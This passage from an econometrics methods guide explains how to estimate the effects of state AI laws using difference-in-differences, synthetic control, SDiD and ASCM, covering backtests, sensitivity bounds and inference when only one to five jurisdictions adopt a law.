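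An even split of the weights reproduces the adopter's first four quarters exactly, so SCD uses it. In the held-out quarters, SCD's errors are −0.5 and 0, for a mean squared error of 0.125. DiD's errors are 0.5 and 1, for a mean squared error of 0.625. The analyst therefore chooses SCD and refits its weights on all six quarters, which here gives an even split again.

These are the theorem's quantities, measured over an earlier period. SCD's held-out error is a proxy for its extrapolation error, and DiD's is a proxy for its matching error after the law. The unavoidable error that the theorem subtracts is the same for both methods, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

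This ranking depends on a single quarter, though, because both methods miss by half a point in quarter 5. If the adopter's change in quarter 6 had been +4 instead of +5, SCD would have scored 0.625 and DiD 0.125, reversing the ranking. One large employer's hiring freeze could cause that difference. An analyst can check the ranking by repeating the exercise with several cut-off dates, but most AI laws won't have a long enough record for this. An analyst with 37 months of data who holds out the last 12 has 25 left for fitting, too few to determine the weights on more than about 25 donors.

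A backtest is a good way to detect weights that were fitted to noise. If the adopter had a few unusually strong quarters, SCD will give more weight to donors that happened to have them too, and the adopter and those donors will then drift back towards their normal levels at different speeds. Basu and Small cite this regression to the mean as a reason to avoid matching on past outcomes. The held-out quarters would also reveal an adopter whose economy had been changing for some time. They can't reveal a change that arrives with the law, and if nothing much happened during quarters 5 and 6, they make SCD's weights look more stable than they are. The error two quarters ahead is also a poor guide to the error two years ahead.

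### Backtests on the donors

The donors do have outcomes for the period after the law. The analyst can take each donor in turn, pretend that it adopted the law on the real date, and estimate the "effect" with the remaining donors, leaving out the true adopter. Since the donor had no law, the right answer is zero unless the law changed behaviour across borders, and the square of each estimate is its error. The average over all donors gives one score for DiD and one for SCD. (The next section uses the same exercise to compute p-values. Here it only ranks the methods.)

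Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, did this on a large scale at the Federal Reserve Board. They invented events in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia in 31 months between 1992 and 2022, then ran 13 methods on five economic outcomes, producing more than 134,000 estimates. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods relative to DiD, so a negative figure means the method had a smaller error than DiD.

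| Outcome | Synthetic control | Elastic-net synthetic control | SDiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | −16% | +248% | −20% |
| Labour force participation | −10% | +13% | −11% |
| Employment growth, seasonally adjusted | +8% | +78% | +8% |
| Employment growth, unadjusted | −4% | −9% | −8% |
| House-price growth | −60% | −65% | +25% |

None of the three is exactly SCD. Their synthetic control matches levels and then subtracts the gap in the last month before the event. The elastic-net version matches changes, as SCD does, but allows negative weights. SDiD, the hybrid that Arkhangelsky and colleagues proposed, weights the earlier periods as well as the donors and then computes a DiD. Coglianese and Fang conclude that no method is always best, and they attribute the erratic results of the synthetic-control methods to overfitting. More freedom in choosing weights improves the estimates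 for house prices but makes them much worse for unemployment. An analyst therefore can't borrow a ranking of methods from studies of other outcomes, and has to run the backtest on AI postings or whatever else the law is supposed to affect.

The size of the error depended at least as much on which state was assigned the invented event as on which method was used. Errors were small for large, varied states such as Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio and large for Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii. The average error across donors may therefore be a poor estimate of the error for an unusual adopter. It seems sensible to focus mainly on donors that resemble the adopter in size and industry, although there will be fewer of them.

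A backtest on the past measures a method's errors in the adopting state before the law, while a backtest on the donors measures them after the law in states that didn't adopt it. If both backtests show smaller errors for the same method, the evidence for it is much stronger than either provides alone. If they point to different methods, the analyst should give more weight to the backtest that better captures the likelier source of error. For example, if the concern is a wave of new chatbots that affects states to different degrees, the donors' errors after the law are more informative because they include the effects of that wave.

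### How wrong would DiD have to be?

Instead of estimating DiD's error, an analyst can work out how large it would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023) developed the best-known version. Write eₜ for DiD's matching error in quarter t. Their assumption is that from the last quarter before the law onwards,

|eₜ₊₁ − eₜ| ≤ M × B

where B is the largest quarter-to-quarter change in the matching error before the law, and M is a multiple that the analyst varies. With M = 1, the adopter may depart from the donors after the law as fast as it ever did before, but no faster. The departures can accumulate, so in the k-th quarter of the law the true effect lies within k × M × B of the DiD estimate. The conclusion that the law had an effect fails at

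M = |DiD estimate| ÷ (k × B)

In the six-quarter panel, the adopter's lead over the 75/25 comparison grew by 0.5 in four of the five quarterly steps and not at all in the other, so B is 0.5. Suppose the law starts in quarter 7 and DiD gives −1.2 for that quarter. The true effect is between −1.7 and −0.7 with M = 1, and between −2.2 and −0.2 with M = 2. At M = 2.4 the range reaches zero and the conclusion fails. If DiD gives −1.2 again in quarter 8, the range for that quarter reaches zero at M = 1.2, because the error has had twice as long to build up. Accounting for sampling error would lower both values of M.

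*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) examines the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. DiD estimates that the expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points. The conclusion that coverage rose holds until the allowed departure from parallel trends reaches between 1.5 and 2 times the largest one before the expansion. Many published results are less robust. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (2023) re-analysed 37 political science articles with methods that allow for such departures and found only a small minority highly robust.

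B can be calculated from the data, but the analyst has to argue for M. A short record also tends to give a small B, because large deviations have had less time to appear. For AI hiring, a record that begins in 2024 leaves out whatever disruption followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could make the same estimate look sturdier than a longer record would. The symmetric range also ignores direction. In the invented panel, the adopter was steadily gaining on the donors, and if that trend had continued, the true effect in quarter 7 would be −1.7. For such cases, Rambachan and Roth have another version that starts from a continuing trend and limits how sharply it can bend.

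Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, object that violations of parallel trends before a law do not always predict those after it. They assume that later violations are no worse than earlier ones only if the earlier ones were below a limit set in advance. Above the limit, they draw no conclusion. They re-analysed a Vietnamese reform that abolished district councils in some provinces. Two outcomes had earlier violations below the limit and received wider confidence intervals than usual, but the trends for agricultural centres diverged so much that they reported no estimate. If the assumption holds, the intervals remain valid for studies that pass this test, which removes the selection problem that Roth identified.

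An analyst can't apply these bounds to SCD unchanged. SCD's weights are chosen to make its matching error before the law close to zero, so a multiple of that error is also close to zero. The analyst has to apply the multiple to the held-out errors from a backtest instead.

### Averaging the two methods

If the backtests are close, an analyst may want to average the two estimates. Kellogg and co-authors (2021) proposed a similar average, though Rincón and Song point out that it combines synthetic control with matching, not with DiD. Matching compares the adopter with its most similar donors. The same idea works for DiD and SCD. In the six-quarter panel, the average that does best in the held-out quarters gives SCD a weight of 0.75 and DiD a weight of 0.25. Its errors are −0.25 and 0.25, so its mean squared error is 0.0625, half of SCD's.

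However, averaging two weighted averages produces a third, here with 56 per cent on state D and 44 per cent on state E, so it uses no information that the other two lacked. It does well because the methods missed in opposite directions in quarter 5. If both had missed in the same direction, its error would have fallen between theirs. And if the adopter's change in quarter 6 had been +4, the best share for SCD would have been 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

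Augmented synthetic control (ASCM), a more complex hybrid, uses a regression to correct for any gap that ordinary synthetic control leaves before the law. Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026), in *Small Samples and Short Panels*, tested ASCM and SDiD on simulated data modelled on teenagers' soda consumption, with five periods before the policy and as few as six donors. Both had moderate bias, almost always below a tenth of a standard deviation, and ASCM usually had less. But the simulated cities kept the same underlying traits throughout, so these results don't show how either method performs when the adopter's traits change.

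*Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (Sun, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proposes a "doubly robust" estimator, meaning one that gives the right answer if either of two assumptions holds. Roughly, the estimator finds the donor weights that reproduce the adopter's outcomes before the law, runs a separate DiD against each donor, and averages those DiDs with the weights. If the adopter would have moved in parallel with every donor without the law, each DiD is right and so is any average of them. If the weights would have gone on reproducing the adopter's outcomes exactly, the errors in the separate DiDs cancel in the average.

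Both assumptions are hard to satisfy, though it helps somewhat that they need to hold only among firms with the same observed characteristics, such as size and industry. Parallel trends must hold with each donor. The analyst can partly check this, because donors that all move in parallel with the adopter must also move in parallel with each other. States D and E do not, since D rose by 1 and E by 5 in quarter 5. The synthetic-control assumption requires an exact match with stable weights, at least as many periods as donors, and many firms in every state.

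Neither assumption covers the case where DiD has the advantage. There, the adopter resembled some other mixture of donors before the law but would have moved in parallel with the donor pool's average after it, though not with every donor. The doubly robust estimator uses weights from before the law, so in this case it errs along with SCD. Sun and colleagues show that it performs well in simulations where parallel trends holds, where the synthetic-control match holds, and where both do. It therefore protects an SCD user against a poor match when the donors all move together, which is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests.

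### Why agreement between the methods proves little

Analysts often report DiD and SCD side by side and treat similar answers as confirmation. With the same baseline, each estimate is the adopter's change minus a weighted average of the donors' changes. Subtract one from the other and the adopter disappears:

DiD estimate − SCD estimate = Σⱼ (SCD weight on j − DiD weight on j) × (donor j's change)

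So when the two estimates agree, the analyst has learned only that two mixtures of donors moved alike after the law. If a large AI company in the adopting state collapsed in the month the law took effect, both estimates would include the full effect of the collapse and would agree as closely as before. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) make the general point in *Identification multiplicity across study designs* that adding the same bias to every analysis leaves every comparison between them unchanged. Agreement is therefore evidence only about the assumptions on which the analyses differ.

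Because both estimates use the adopter's series, a disagreement between them is also easy to misread. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The standard error of their difference is then √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or about 0.45. Estimates of −1 and −2 have 95 per cent confidence intervals that share about three quarters of their length, yet the difference between them is more than twice its standard error. Something is wrong with at least one of the estimates, but the comparison doesn't show which. An analyst willing to assume only that one of the two is right can report a range that covers both intervals.

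An analyst who chooses a method after seeing the results can pick whichever answer looks better. In the California tobacco data, the estimate ranged from 11 to 27 packs a year depending on the method. Choosing by a test on the data can also introduce bias. In Bilinski and Hatfield's simulations, reporting the trend-adjusted estimate only after a particular test result sometimes produced more bias than ignoring the drift.

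The safest course is to write down the analysis rule before seeing any outcomes from after the law, for the donors as well as the adopter. The rule should specify the donor pool, the baseline, the held-out periods, and which method becomes the main estimate if the two backtests conflict. The donors' outcomes matter because the adopter's cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so anyone who has the weights and the donors' outcomes after the law already knows which method will give the larger effect. The text of an AI law usually gives its starting date well in advance, so the analyst can write the rule before the law takes effect.

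## How reliable are the estimates with one to five adopters?

An analyst who has fixed the method in advance still has to work out how far the estimate could be from the truth by chance. Standard errors are meant to measure this, but the ones most DiD studies report are badly wrong when only a handful of jurisdictions adopt the law.

### What ten thousand firms can show

Suppose an AI law has no effect at all. The adopter's AI postings will still change by a different amount from the donors', because other things happen in the state. An employer moves out, or the legislature cuts a subsidy. Say that such events shift the change in a state's postings with a standard deviation of 1 job per 1,000, and that single firms vary around their state's average with a standard deviation of 20. With n firms in the adopter's data,

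variance of the adopter's average change = 1² + 20² ÷ n

With 10,000 firms, the second term is 0.04 and the standard deviation of the average is 1.02. A standard error that treats the firms as independent includes only the second term, so it is 0.2. With a million firms it would fall to 0.02, while the true standard deviation would stay at about 1. Even if the donor pool is so large that its own noise averages out, an analyst who uses the standard error of 0.2 will find a "significant" effect of this law, which has no effect, about 70 per cent of the time.

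Some methods, including Rincón and Song's confidence intervals for SCD, deliberately count only the firm-level part of the error. Rincón and Song take every set of donor weights that the data from before the law do not rule out, compute the estimate for each set with a margin for sampling error, and report the full range. The intervals are cautious about sampling error, and in their simulations the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect at least 99 per cent of the time. But, as in their theorem, they treat state-wide events as fixed, and they assume that some mixture of donors exactly reproduces the adopter's untreated changes, both before and after the law. If so, no state-wide event can separate the adopter from its mixture, and sampling is the only remaining source of error.

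Sampling error was worth measuring in the study of Arizona's hiring law. The survey it used had 1,944 respondents in Arizona in January 2006, so the measured share of non-citizen Hispanic residents would vary from month to month even if the true share stayed the same. An analyst who has nearly every online job posting in a state has almost no sampling error, so intervals that reflect only sampling error would shrink towards a single point, whatever else happened in the state that year.

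Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, a survey they updated in May 2026, work out what such an interval covers when the match is not exact. With one adopter and one donor, it is a valid interval for

effect of the law + adopter's state-wide shock − donor's state-wide shock

They point out that this sum has no clear causal meaning. In the invented example, the interval would extend 0.4 on either side of the estimate and would contain the law's real effect only about 30 per cent of the time. They repeat an earlier survey's advice to report such intervals together with bounds on how far the trends depart from parallel, such as M times the largest earlier departure.

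### Why clustering by state fails

The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors by state, which lets firms in the same state be correlated in any way. In a DiD with a single starting date, this amounts to computing each state's change from before the law to after it and comparing the adopters' average with the donors' average. With N₁ adopters and N₀ donors, the variance of the estimate is

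σ₁² ÷ N₁ + σ₀² ÷ N₀

where σ₁² is the variance of the changes among adopters and σ₀² the variance among donors. The software estimates σ₁² from how far the adopters lie from their own average. A single adopter is its own average, so the software sets σ₁² to zero. With 100 donors, and adopters as noisy as donors, the true variance is 1.01σ² and the estimate is about 0.01σ². The reported standard error is therefore about a tenth of the right size.

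Alvarez and colleagues simulated this case with one to five adopters, 100 donors, and no effect. A test at the 5 per cent level should then reject the hypothesis of no effect 5 per cent of the time.

| Number of adopters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples in which the test wrongly finds an effect | 84% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 15% |

More donors make the problem worse, because the estimated variance shrinks as donors are added and the true variance doesn't. By the same algebra, the test would wrongly find an effect about 78 per cent of the time with 49 donors and 95 per cent of the time with 1,000. More adopters help, but slowly. With two adopters, the average squared distance from their shared mean is only half the true variance, and with five it is still a fifth too small. The test also compares the result with a normal distribution, which is appropriate only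 when the analyst knows the variance well, and five adopters give at best a rough estimate of it.

These conditions were favourable because every outcome came from the same normal distribution, and Alvarez and colleagues warn that the error with five adopters could exceed 15 per cent under other conditions. They recommend against reporting clustered standard errors in a DiD with one treated cluster, although published papers have done so. The difficulty depends on the number of adopters rather than their share, so a law with 50 adopters among 5,000 jurisdictions poses no special difficulty, while one with two adopters among ten does.

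The formula doesn't account for how much the adopter's outcome would have varied without the law. The analyst cannot estimate that variation from a single observation of one adopter, and has to use data on the donors or on the adopter's own past instead.

### Taking the noise from the donors

Conley and Taber proposed the best-known version in 2011. The analyst computes each donor's change from before the law to after it and subtracts the donors' average change. The remainders are noise, because the donors had no law. If the adopter's noise follows the same distribution, the spread of the remainders shows how large an "effect" chance can produce.

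A placebo test, such as the one on California's tobacco programme, does nearly the same thing with each donor in turn as the pretend adopter. Suppose the estimate for the real adopter is −1.8 and there are 19 donors. One donor has a placebo estimate of +2.3, and the others all lie between −1.8 and +1.8. The adopter then has the second-largest estimate, ignoring signs, out of 20, and

placebo p-value = (1 + donors with an estimate at least as large) ÷ (J + 1) = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10

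where J is the number of donors. Conley and Taber's original formula leaves out the two ones, which gives 1 ÷ 19, or 0.053. If no donor had matched the adopter, it would have given a p-value of exactly zero, which is absurd with 19 donors. Alvarez and colleagues prove that counting the adopter itself makes the test exact for any number of donors, provided the noise is independent across states and has the same distribution in each, and they recommend this version. It differs in one detail from the backtest on donors, which leaves the true adopter out. Here the adopter joins the comparison group whenever a donor takes its place, because under the hypothesis of no effect its outcomes are ordinary untreated outcomes.

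With one adopter and J donors, the smallest possible p-value in a placebo test is 1 ÷ (J + 1). An analyst needs 19 donors to reach 0.05 and 20 to get below it. With nine donor countries, the p-value can't go below 0.10, however large the law's effect. A low minimum doesn't make the test sensitive. With 49 donor states the minimum is 0.02, but reaching it requires the adopter's result to be more extreme than that of even the most erratic state.

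There are two ways to justify the calculation. The first treats the outcomes as fixed and assumes that chance decides which state gets the law, as in an experiment. That is hard to believe of AI laws, because legislators choose whether to pass them. The second treats the adopting state as fixed and the events that affect each state's outcome as random. It allows for legislators' choices, but it requires the adopter's noise to have the same distribution as the donors'.

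State size is the obvious reason to doubt this. In the earlier example, a state with 10,000 firms has a standard deviation of 1.02 and a state with 100 firms has one of 2.24, because sampling noise averages out less with fewer firms. If the small state adopts a useless law and all the donors are large, a nominal 5 per cent test gives a false positive about 37 per cent of the time. If a large state adopts and the donors are small, the test almost never detects an effect, even when there is one. Ferman and Pinto, in a separate 2019 paper, estimate how noise varies with size among the donors and rescale the donors' remainders to the adopter's size. This requires many donors and corrects only for traits the analyst can observe. Comparing the adopter only with states of similar size is simpler, but if there are only nine such states, the smallest possible p-value goes back up to 0.10.

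Hagemann offers another test for a single adopter. The analyst sets a limit on how many times larger the variance of the adopter's average could be than that of the least noisy donor, and the test allows for a difference up to that limit. The analyst can also find the ratio at which a significant result stops being significant, so that readers can judge whether an adopter that noisy is plausible. The method needs large clusters whose averages are roughly normal. Because the ratio concerns the adopter's outcome under the law, it can also allow for an effect that varies by chance.

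Except for Hagemann's, these donor-based tests in their standard form can test only whether the law had no effect or shifted the outcome by some fixed amount. Donors cannot show how much the law's effect varies by chance. Suppose an AI audit rule has a large effect if a powerful new hiring model comes out that year and almost none otherwise. The average effect over both possibilities then differs from the effect that occurred, and one adopter in one year provides only a single draw. Alvarez and colleagues discuss settling for the effect that occurred, and show that the same intervals remain valid as prediction intervals for it.

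### Taking the noise from earlier periods

The adopter's own record is the other source. The analyst computes the gap between the adopter and its comparison in every period and asks whether the gap under the law is unusually large. With one period under the law and T periods in all,

p-value = (number of periods with a gap at least as large as the one under the law) ÷ T

The count includes the law's own period, so the floor is 1 ÷ T.

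Unlike donor-based tests, this approach still works if the adopter is ten times noisier than the donors, or if the same shocks hit neighbouring states, because it compares the adopter only with itself. But it needs a long record, and the gaps have to behave the same way throughout, without trends or long memory. Donor-based tests don't have these requirements, because they collapse each state's history into a single change.

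Synthetic control raises a difficulty of its own. Because its weights minimise the gaps before the law, the gap after it looks large by comparison even when the law did nothing. In an extreme case, 25 donors and 20 earlier months, the earlier gaps may be almost zero and any later gap would look alarming. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu published a solution in 2021, called conformal inference. The analyst

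1. assumes a value for the law's effect, say −3, and adds 3 back to the adopter's outcome under the law;
2. chooses the weights again, using all T periods, including those under the law;
3. computes the gaps and the p-value;
4. repeats this for other values, and keeps every value with a p-value above 0.05 as the 95 per cent confidence interval.

Any overfitting in step 2 shrinks the gap in the period under the law as much as the gaps in the other periods. If the untreated outcomes are exchangeable over time, meaning that shuffling the periods would not change their joint distribution, the test is exact for any number of periods. If they are correlated over time, the test is only approximately valid, and only when the record is long.

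With fewer than 20 periods, step 4 never discards any effect size, so the interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. For example, adding one quarter under the law to the six-quarter panel from the last section gives seven periods, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.14.

An AI law that took effect in January 2026 would do better on this count. The 37 months since the release of ChatGPT plus the first month under the law make 38 periods, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.026. But a state whose hiring is ahead of its comparison in March is usually still ahead in April, so the 38 months provide fewer than 38 independent observations. And if the spread of AI tools made states' hiring diverge faster in 2025 than in 2023, the early gaps understate how large the later ones would be without the law.

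### Two to five adopters

A second adopter makes new tests possible, though most have little power with so few adopters. One test flips the signs of the estimated effects. Suppose five states adopt and the estimated effects are −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5 and −3, for an average of −2. If the law did nothing, and each state's error was as likely to be positive as negative, then all 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to these five numbers were equally likely. Only two of them, all minus and all plus, give an average as far from zero as 2, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625.

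With five adopters, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, however large the effects. With two, it cannot fall below 0.5. The test therefore never rejects at the 5 per cent level with fewer than six adopters, or at the 10 per cent level with fewer than five. Its advantage is that it allows some adopters to be noisier than others and the law's effect to vary by chance. The wild bootstrap, a popular resampling method for clustered data, has the same limit when the analyst imposes the hypothesis of no effect and has many donors. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the two tests coincide in that case.

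The placebo test gains much more from extra adopters, at least in principle. With nine donors, there are ten ways to place the law if there is one adopter and 55 if there are two, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.018. Alvarez and colleagues compared the power of four tests in simulations with 30 donors, five periods before the law and five after it, and two to ten adopters. The placebo test detected real effects most often in every case. However, all four tests were valid in that setting because the simulated states were equally noisy and the effect was constant, and the extra power is no use where those conditions fail.

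The adopters' errors also have to be independent. If three neighbouring states pass the same AI law and one regional recession hits all three, their errors no longer average out.

Alvarez and colleagues advise analysts with few adopters to discard methods that the data rule out, such as conformal inference when the record is short, then choose the method whose assumptions are most believable in their case, using power only to break ties. An alternative is to run every test with reasonable assumptions and report the largest p-value, which is safe as long as at least one test is valid. But one weak test can make a significant result impossible. With three adopters, for example, including the sign-flipping test means the reported p-value can never be below 0.25.

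### How SDiD and ASCM work

Two newer estimators are popular in small samples, and each uses one of these two kinds of inference. A new set of invented figures, in which the adopter is above both donors throughout, illustrates how they work.

| AI jobs per 1,000 postings | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| State F | 8 | 12 | 11.5 |
| State G | 6 | 8 | 8 |

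Synthetic difference-in-differences (SDiD) takes three steps. The analyst first weights the donors as in SCD. The adopter rose by 5, F by 4 and G by 2, so F gets all the weight. (The actual method also penalises concentrated weights, which the example ignores.)

In the second step, which is new, the analyst weights the earlier periods so that each donor's weighted past predicts its outcome after the law, up to a constant that is the same for all donors. Here the earlier year gets a weight of one quarter and the later year three quarters. F's baseline is then 11 and G's is 7.5, and both donors rose by 0.5 from their baselines. A year in which donors behaved differently from how they did after the law would receive little weight.

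In the third step, the analyst computes a DiD with both sets of weights. The adopter's baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 15 = 13.75, so its postings rose by 0.25. F's postings rose by 0.5, so the estimate is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. SCD, which uses the last year before the law as its baseline, would give −0.5.

Augmented synthetic control (ASCM) starts from ordinary synthetic control, which matches levels. No mixture of donors reaches the adopter's level, so F again gets all the weight, and the synthetic figure after the law is 11.5. The estimated effect would then be +2.5, but most of that is the adopter's old lead. ASCM regresses the donors' later outcomes on their earlier ones to estimate how much of that lead should persist. This example uses only the year before the law, to keep the arithmetic short. G was 4 below F then and 3.5 below F afterwards, which gives a slope of 0.875. Ridge regression,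 the usual choice, shrinks slopes towards zero to avoid overfitting, say to 0.8 here. The adopter was 3 above F, so the analyst adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the synthetic figure. That raises it to 13.9 and lowers the estimated effect to +0.1.

With several adopters, both methods match the average of the adopters' outcomes.

When adopters are few, the analyst usually estimates the noise in SDiD from the donors. The software resamples the donors many times, assigns a pretend law at random to as many of them as there were real adopters, and takes the variance of the resulting estimates. This is the only one of SDiD's three variance methods that works with a single adopter, and it assumes that adopters and donors are equally noisy. For ASCM, the analyst estimates the noise from the periods before adoption, using conformal inference.

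### How often the intervals contain the truth

The theory behind SDiD requires a long record, many donors, and either many adopters or many periods under the law. A new AI law in one state has neither many adopters nor many periods. Stewart and colleagues simulated how both methods perform in such cases. They used the soda data, which cover seven American cities every two years from 2007 to 2017, and average log wages in the 50 states over 40 years. They estimated the common trends and each place's exposure to them, then drew new places with similar exposures. They made places with high outcomes more likely to adopt and set the effect to zero. They ran 1,900 simulations for each setting.

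The table gives the coverage of the nominal 95 per cent intervals, or how often they contained the true effect of zero, in the wage simulations with one adopter. The simulations with 6 periods have 5 before the law and 1 after, those with 20 have 15 before and 5 after, and those with 40 have 30 before and 10 after.

| Donors | SDiD, 6 periods | SDiD, 20 periods | SDiD, 40 periods | ASCM, 6 periods | ASCM, 20 periods | ASCM, 40 periods |
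|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.7% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 100% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 100% | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| 25 | 93.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 100% | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| 40 | 93.9% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

SDiD's coverage depends on the number of donors and hardly at all on the number of periods, as expected, since it estimates noise from the donors, whereas ASCM's depends on periods and hardly at all on donors. With six periods, ASCM's coverage is 100 per cent because its p-value cannot fall below 1/6, so the interval includes every possible effect.

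An estimate can have good coverage and still be too imprecise to be informative. In the soda simulations with one adopter and 40 donors, the SDiD estimates had a standard deviation of 0.40, measured in units of the usual difference between cities in the same year. An estimate would have to exceed about 0.8 of those units to be statistically significant. The true effect would have to be about 1.1 units, more than the usual difference between cities, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Increasing the number of donors from 6 to 40 cut the standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.40, and increasing the number of adopters from one to six, with 40 donors, cut it further to 0.19. However, an analyst can usually get more adopters only by waiting for other jurisdictions to act.

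Neither ASCM nor SDiD was consistently more precise. ASCM did better in nearly all the soda simulations. SDiD did better in most of the wage simulations, and in one setting with a single adopter and ten donors, ASCM's variance was 2.26 times SDiD's.

Stewart and colleagues also simulated wages with parallel trends, where DiD is the right method and the extra flexibility of SDiD and ASCM doesn't help. SDiD's variance was then 1.09 to 2.25 times DiD's, and ASCM's was 1.22 to 1.84 times DiD's. Most of the ratios were below 1.5, which widens a confidence interval by up to about a fifth, while a ratio of 2.25 widens it by half. SDiD's extra variance fell with more donors and rose with longer records. DiD's intervals had coverage close to 95 per cent even with six donors and one adopter, because Stewart and colleagues did not cluster the standard errors. For one adopter they used the classical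 standard error, which estimates the adopter's noise from the donors by assuming that all states are equally noisy, as they were in the simulation.

They recommend DiD as the main analysis if parallel trends is plausible. If it isn't, SDiD needs at least 25 donors when there is one adopter, though as few as ten may be enough with several, and ASCM needs at least 20 periods regardless of the number of donors. The simulations skipped from one adopter to six, so they are not evidence about two to five adopters, the range where AI laws are likely to fall.

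They also found that the version of the standard SDiD package they used greatly understated the standard errors, apparently because of its default optimisation settings, and they had to use a correction from another researcher. An analyst who uses the package without checking it could get intervals that are far too narrow. Running it on donors with a pretend law is an easy way to check for this problem.

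The authors acknowledge that they used only two data sets, that all places adopted at once, and that they generated the outcomes from the kind of model both methods were designed for. They also used default settings and no covariates. For an AI law, the most important limit may be that they drew the adopter's noise from the same distribution as the donors'. The threshold of 25 donors depends on this. If the first state to regulate AI hiring is also the one where a few large AI companies do most of the hiring, its postings will swing more than other states', and SDiD's intervals will be too narrow even with all 49 donors. ASCM's conformal intervals instead assume that the adopter's hiring is no more erratic after the law than before.

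## Are parallel trends plausible for AI outcomes across jurisdictions?

For most AI outcomes, parallel trends is hard to defend with raw figures, but easier once the analyst has chosen a suitable scale and a donor pool that resembles the adopter. The difficulty arises because states don't pass AI laws at random, AI use grows fast, new models change which places grow fastest, a few companies account for much of the activity, and legislatures often pass several policies together. Some of these problems mainly raise DiD's matching error, while others mainly raise SCD's extrapolation error.

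### Which states pass AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied the years 2018 to 2022, when state legislatures enacted 27 of 181 AI bills. States with larger economies and states under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt a law, although both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level. States with high unemployment were less likely to adopt one. States also adopted fewer laws when inflation was high, but inflation was measured nationally, so it can help explain when states legislate, not which ones do. Having a neighbour with an AI law made no detectable difference.

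Later data are harder to interpret, because the states that propose the most bills are not the ones that pass the most laws. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills. The same team's follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), found that bills in richer states also fail more often. By late June 2025, New York had introduced the most AI bills that year and Texas had passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025). Hemant Bhargava and Mark Tamer Soliman count 175 AI laws from 2020 to 2025 in UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most, and California is not in the top ten. Their preliminary results also suggest that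 a state is more likely to legislate after its neighbours do, which Parinandi's team did not find in the earlier years. If states copy their neighbours, the donors most similar to an adopter may also be the most likely to adopt soon and leave the donor pool.

Selection of this kind need not break parallel trends. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, specify the information that decision-makers act on but not how they use it. They show that parallel trends holds for every decision rule based on that information if and only if the information does not predict how much the outcome would change without the law.

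| What lawmakers act on | What must be true without the law | Why AI hiring might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, including events still to come | Every state's outcome would change by the same amount | Hiring visibly changes by different amounts across donors |
| Lasting traits, such as party or the size of the AI sector | States with different traits would change by the same amount on average | A new model may help software-heavy states most |
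| Lasting traits and past outcomes | Gaps between states would neither widen nor close on average | Booms fade, and large AI sectors may add more jobs |
| The law's effect and its cost | The change would be unrelated to either | The law may matter most where AI is spreading fastest |

Ghanem and colleagues want a condition for parallel trends that works for every decision rule because analysts seldom know exactly which rule a government used. American governors surveyed about expanding Medicaid, for example, mentioned budgets, residents' health and expected gains in insurance coverage. Parallel trends can still hold under one rule by coincidence, but an analyst can't count on that.

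The case where lawmakers act on past outcomes has a useful formula. Suppose that without the law a fraction ρ of any gap between states would remain a year later. Then

DiD's bias = (ρ − 1) × (adopter's lead over the donors before the law) + bias from selection on later events

The last term is zero if lawmakers knew nothing about what was coming beyond what past data contain. The unemployment result suggests how ρ could fall below 1. If legislatures regulate AI when jobs are plentiful, an adopter may be in a temporary hiring boom. Suppose it has 2 more AI jobs per 1,000 postings than the donors, and half of that lead would fade within a year. The bias is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so DiD would estimate that a law with no effect cut AI hiring by 1 job per 1,000 postings.

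This regression to the mean also affects SCD, because SCD gives more weight to donors that were booming too. Selection on a temporary boom therefore raises both DiD's matching error and SCD's extrapolation error. Selection on lasting traits mainly raises DiD's matching error, because SCD can match those traits if some donors share them.

The first term of the formula is zero when the adopter has no lead, whatever ρ is. This is a good reason to compare similar states even when the levels cancel out of a DiD. When Ghanem and colleagues re-analysed the Medicaid expansion, controlling for state characteristics removed almost all of the earlier gap between expanding and non-expanding states, and departures from ρ = 1 then hardly mattered. These results concern averages over many possible adopters, though, and a single adopter can still drift by chance.

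### Levels or logs

ρ can also be greater than 1, and for AI outcomes it probably often is. Suppose the number of AI job postings rises from 100 to 200 in the adopting state and from 20 to 40 in the average donor. DiD in levels gives 100 − 20 = +80. DiD in logs, which compares proportional growth, gives 0 because both doubled. If the law did nothing, the formula gives the same answer: every gap doubles, so ρ is 2 and the bias is (2 − 1) × 80 = +80.

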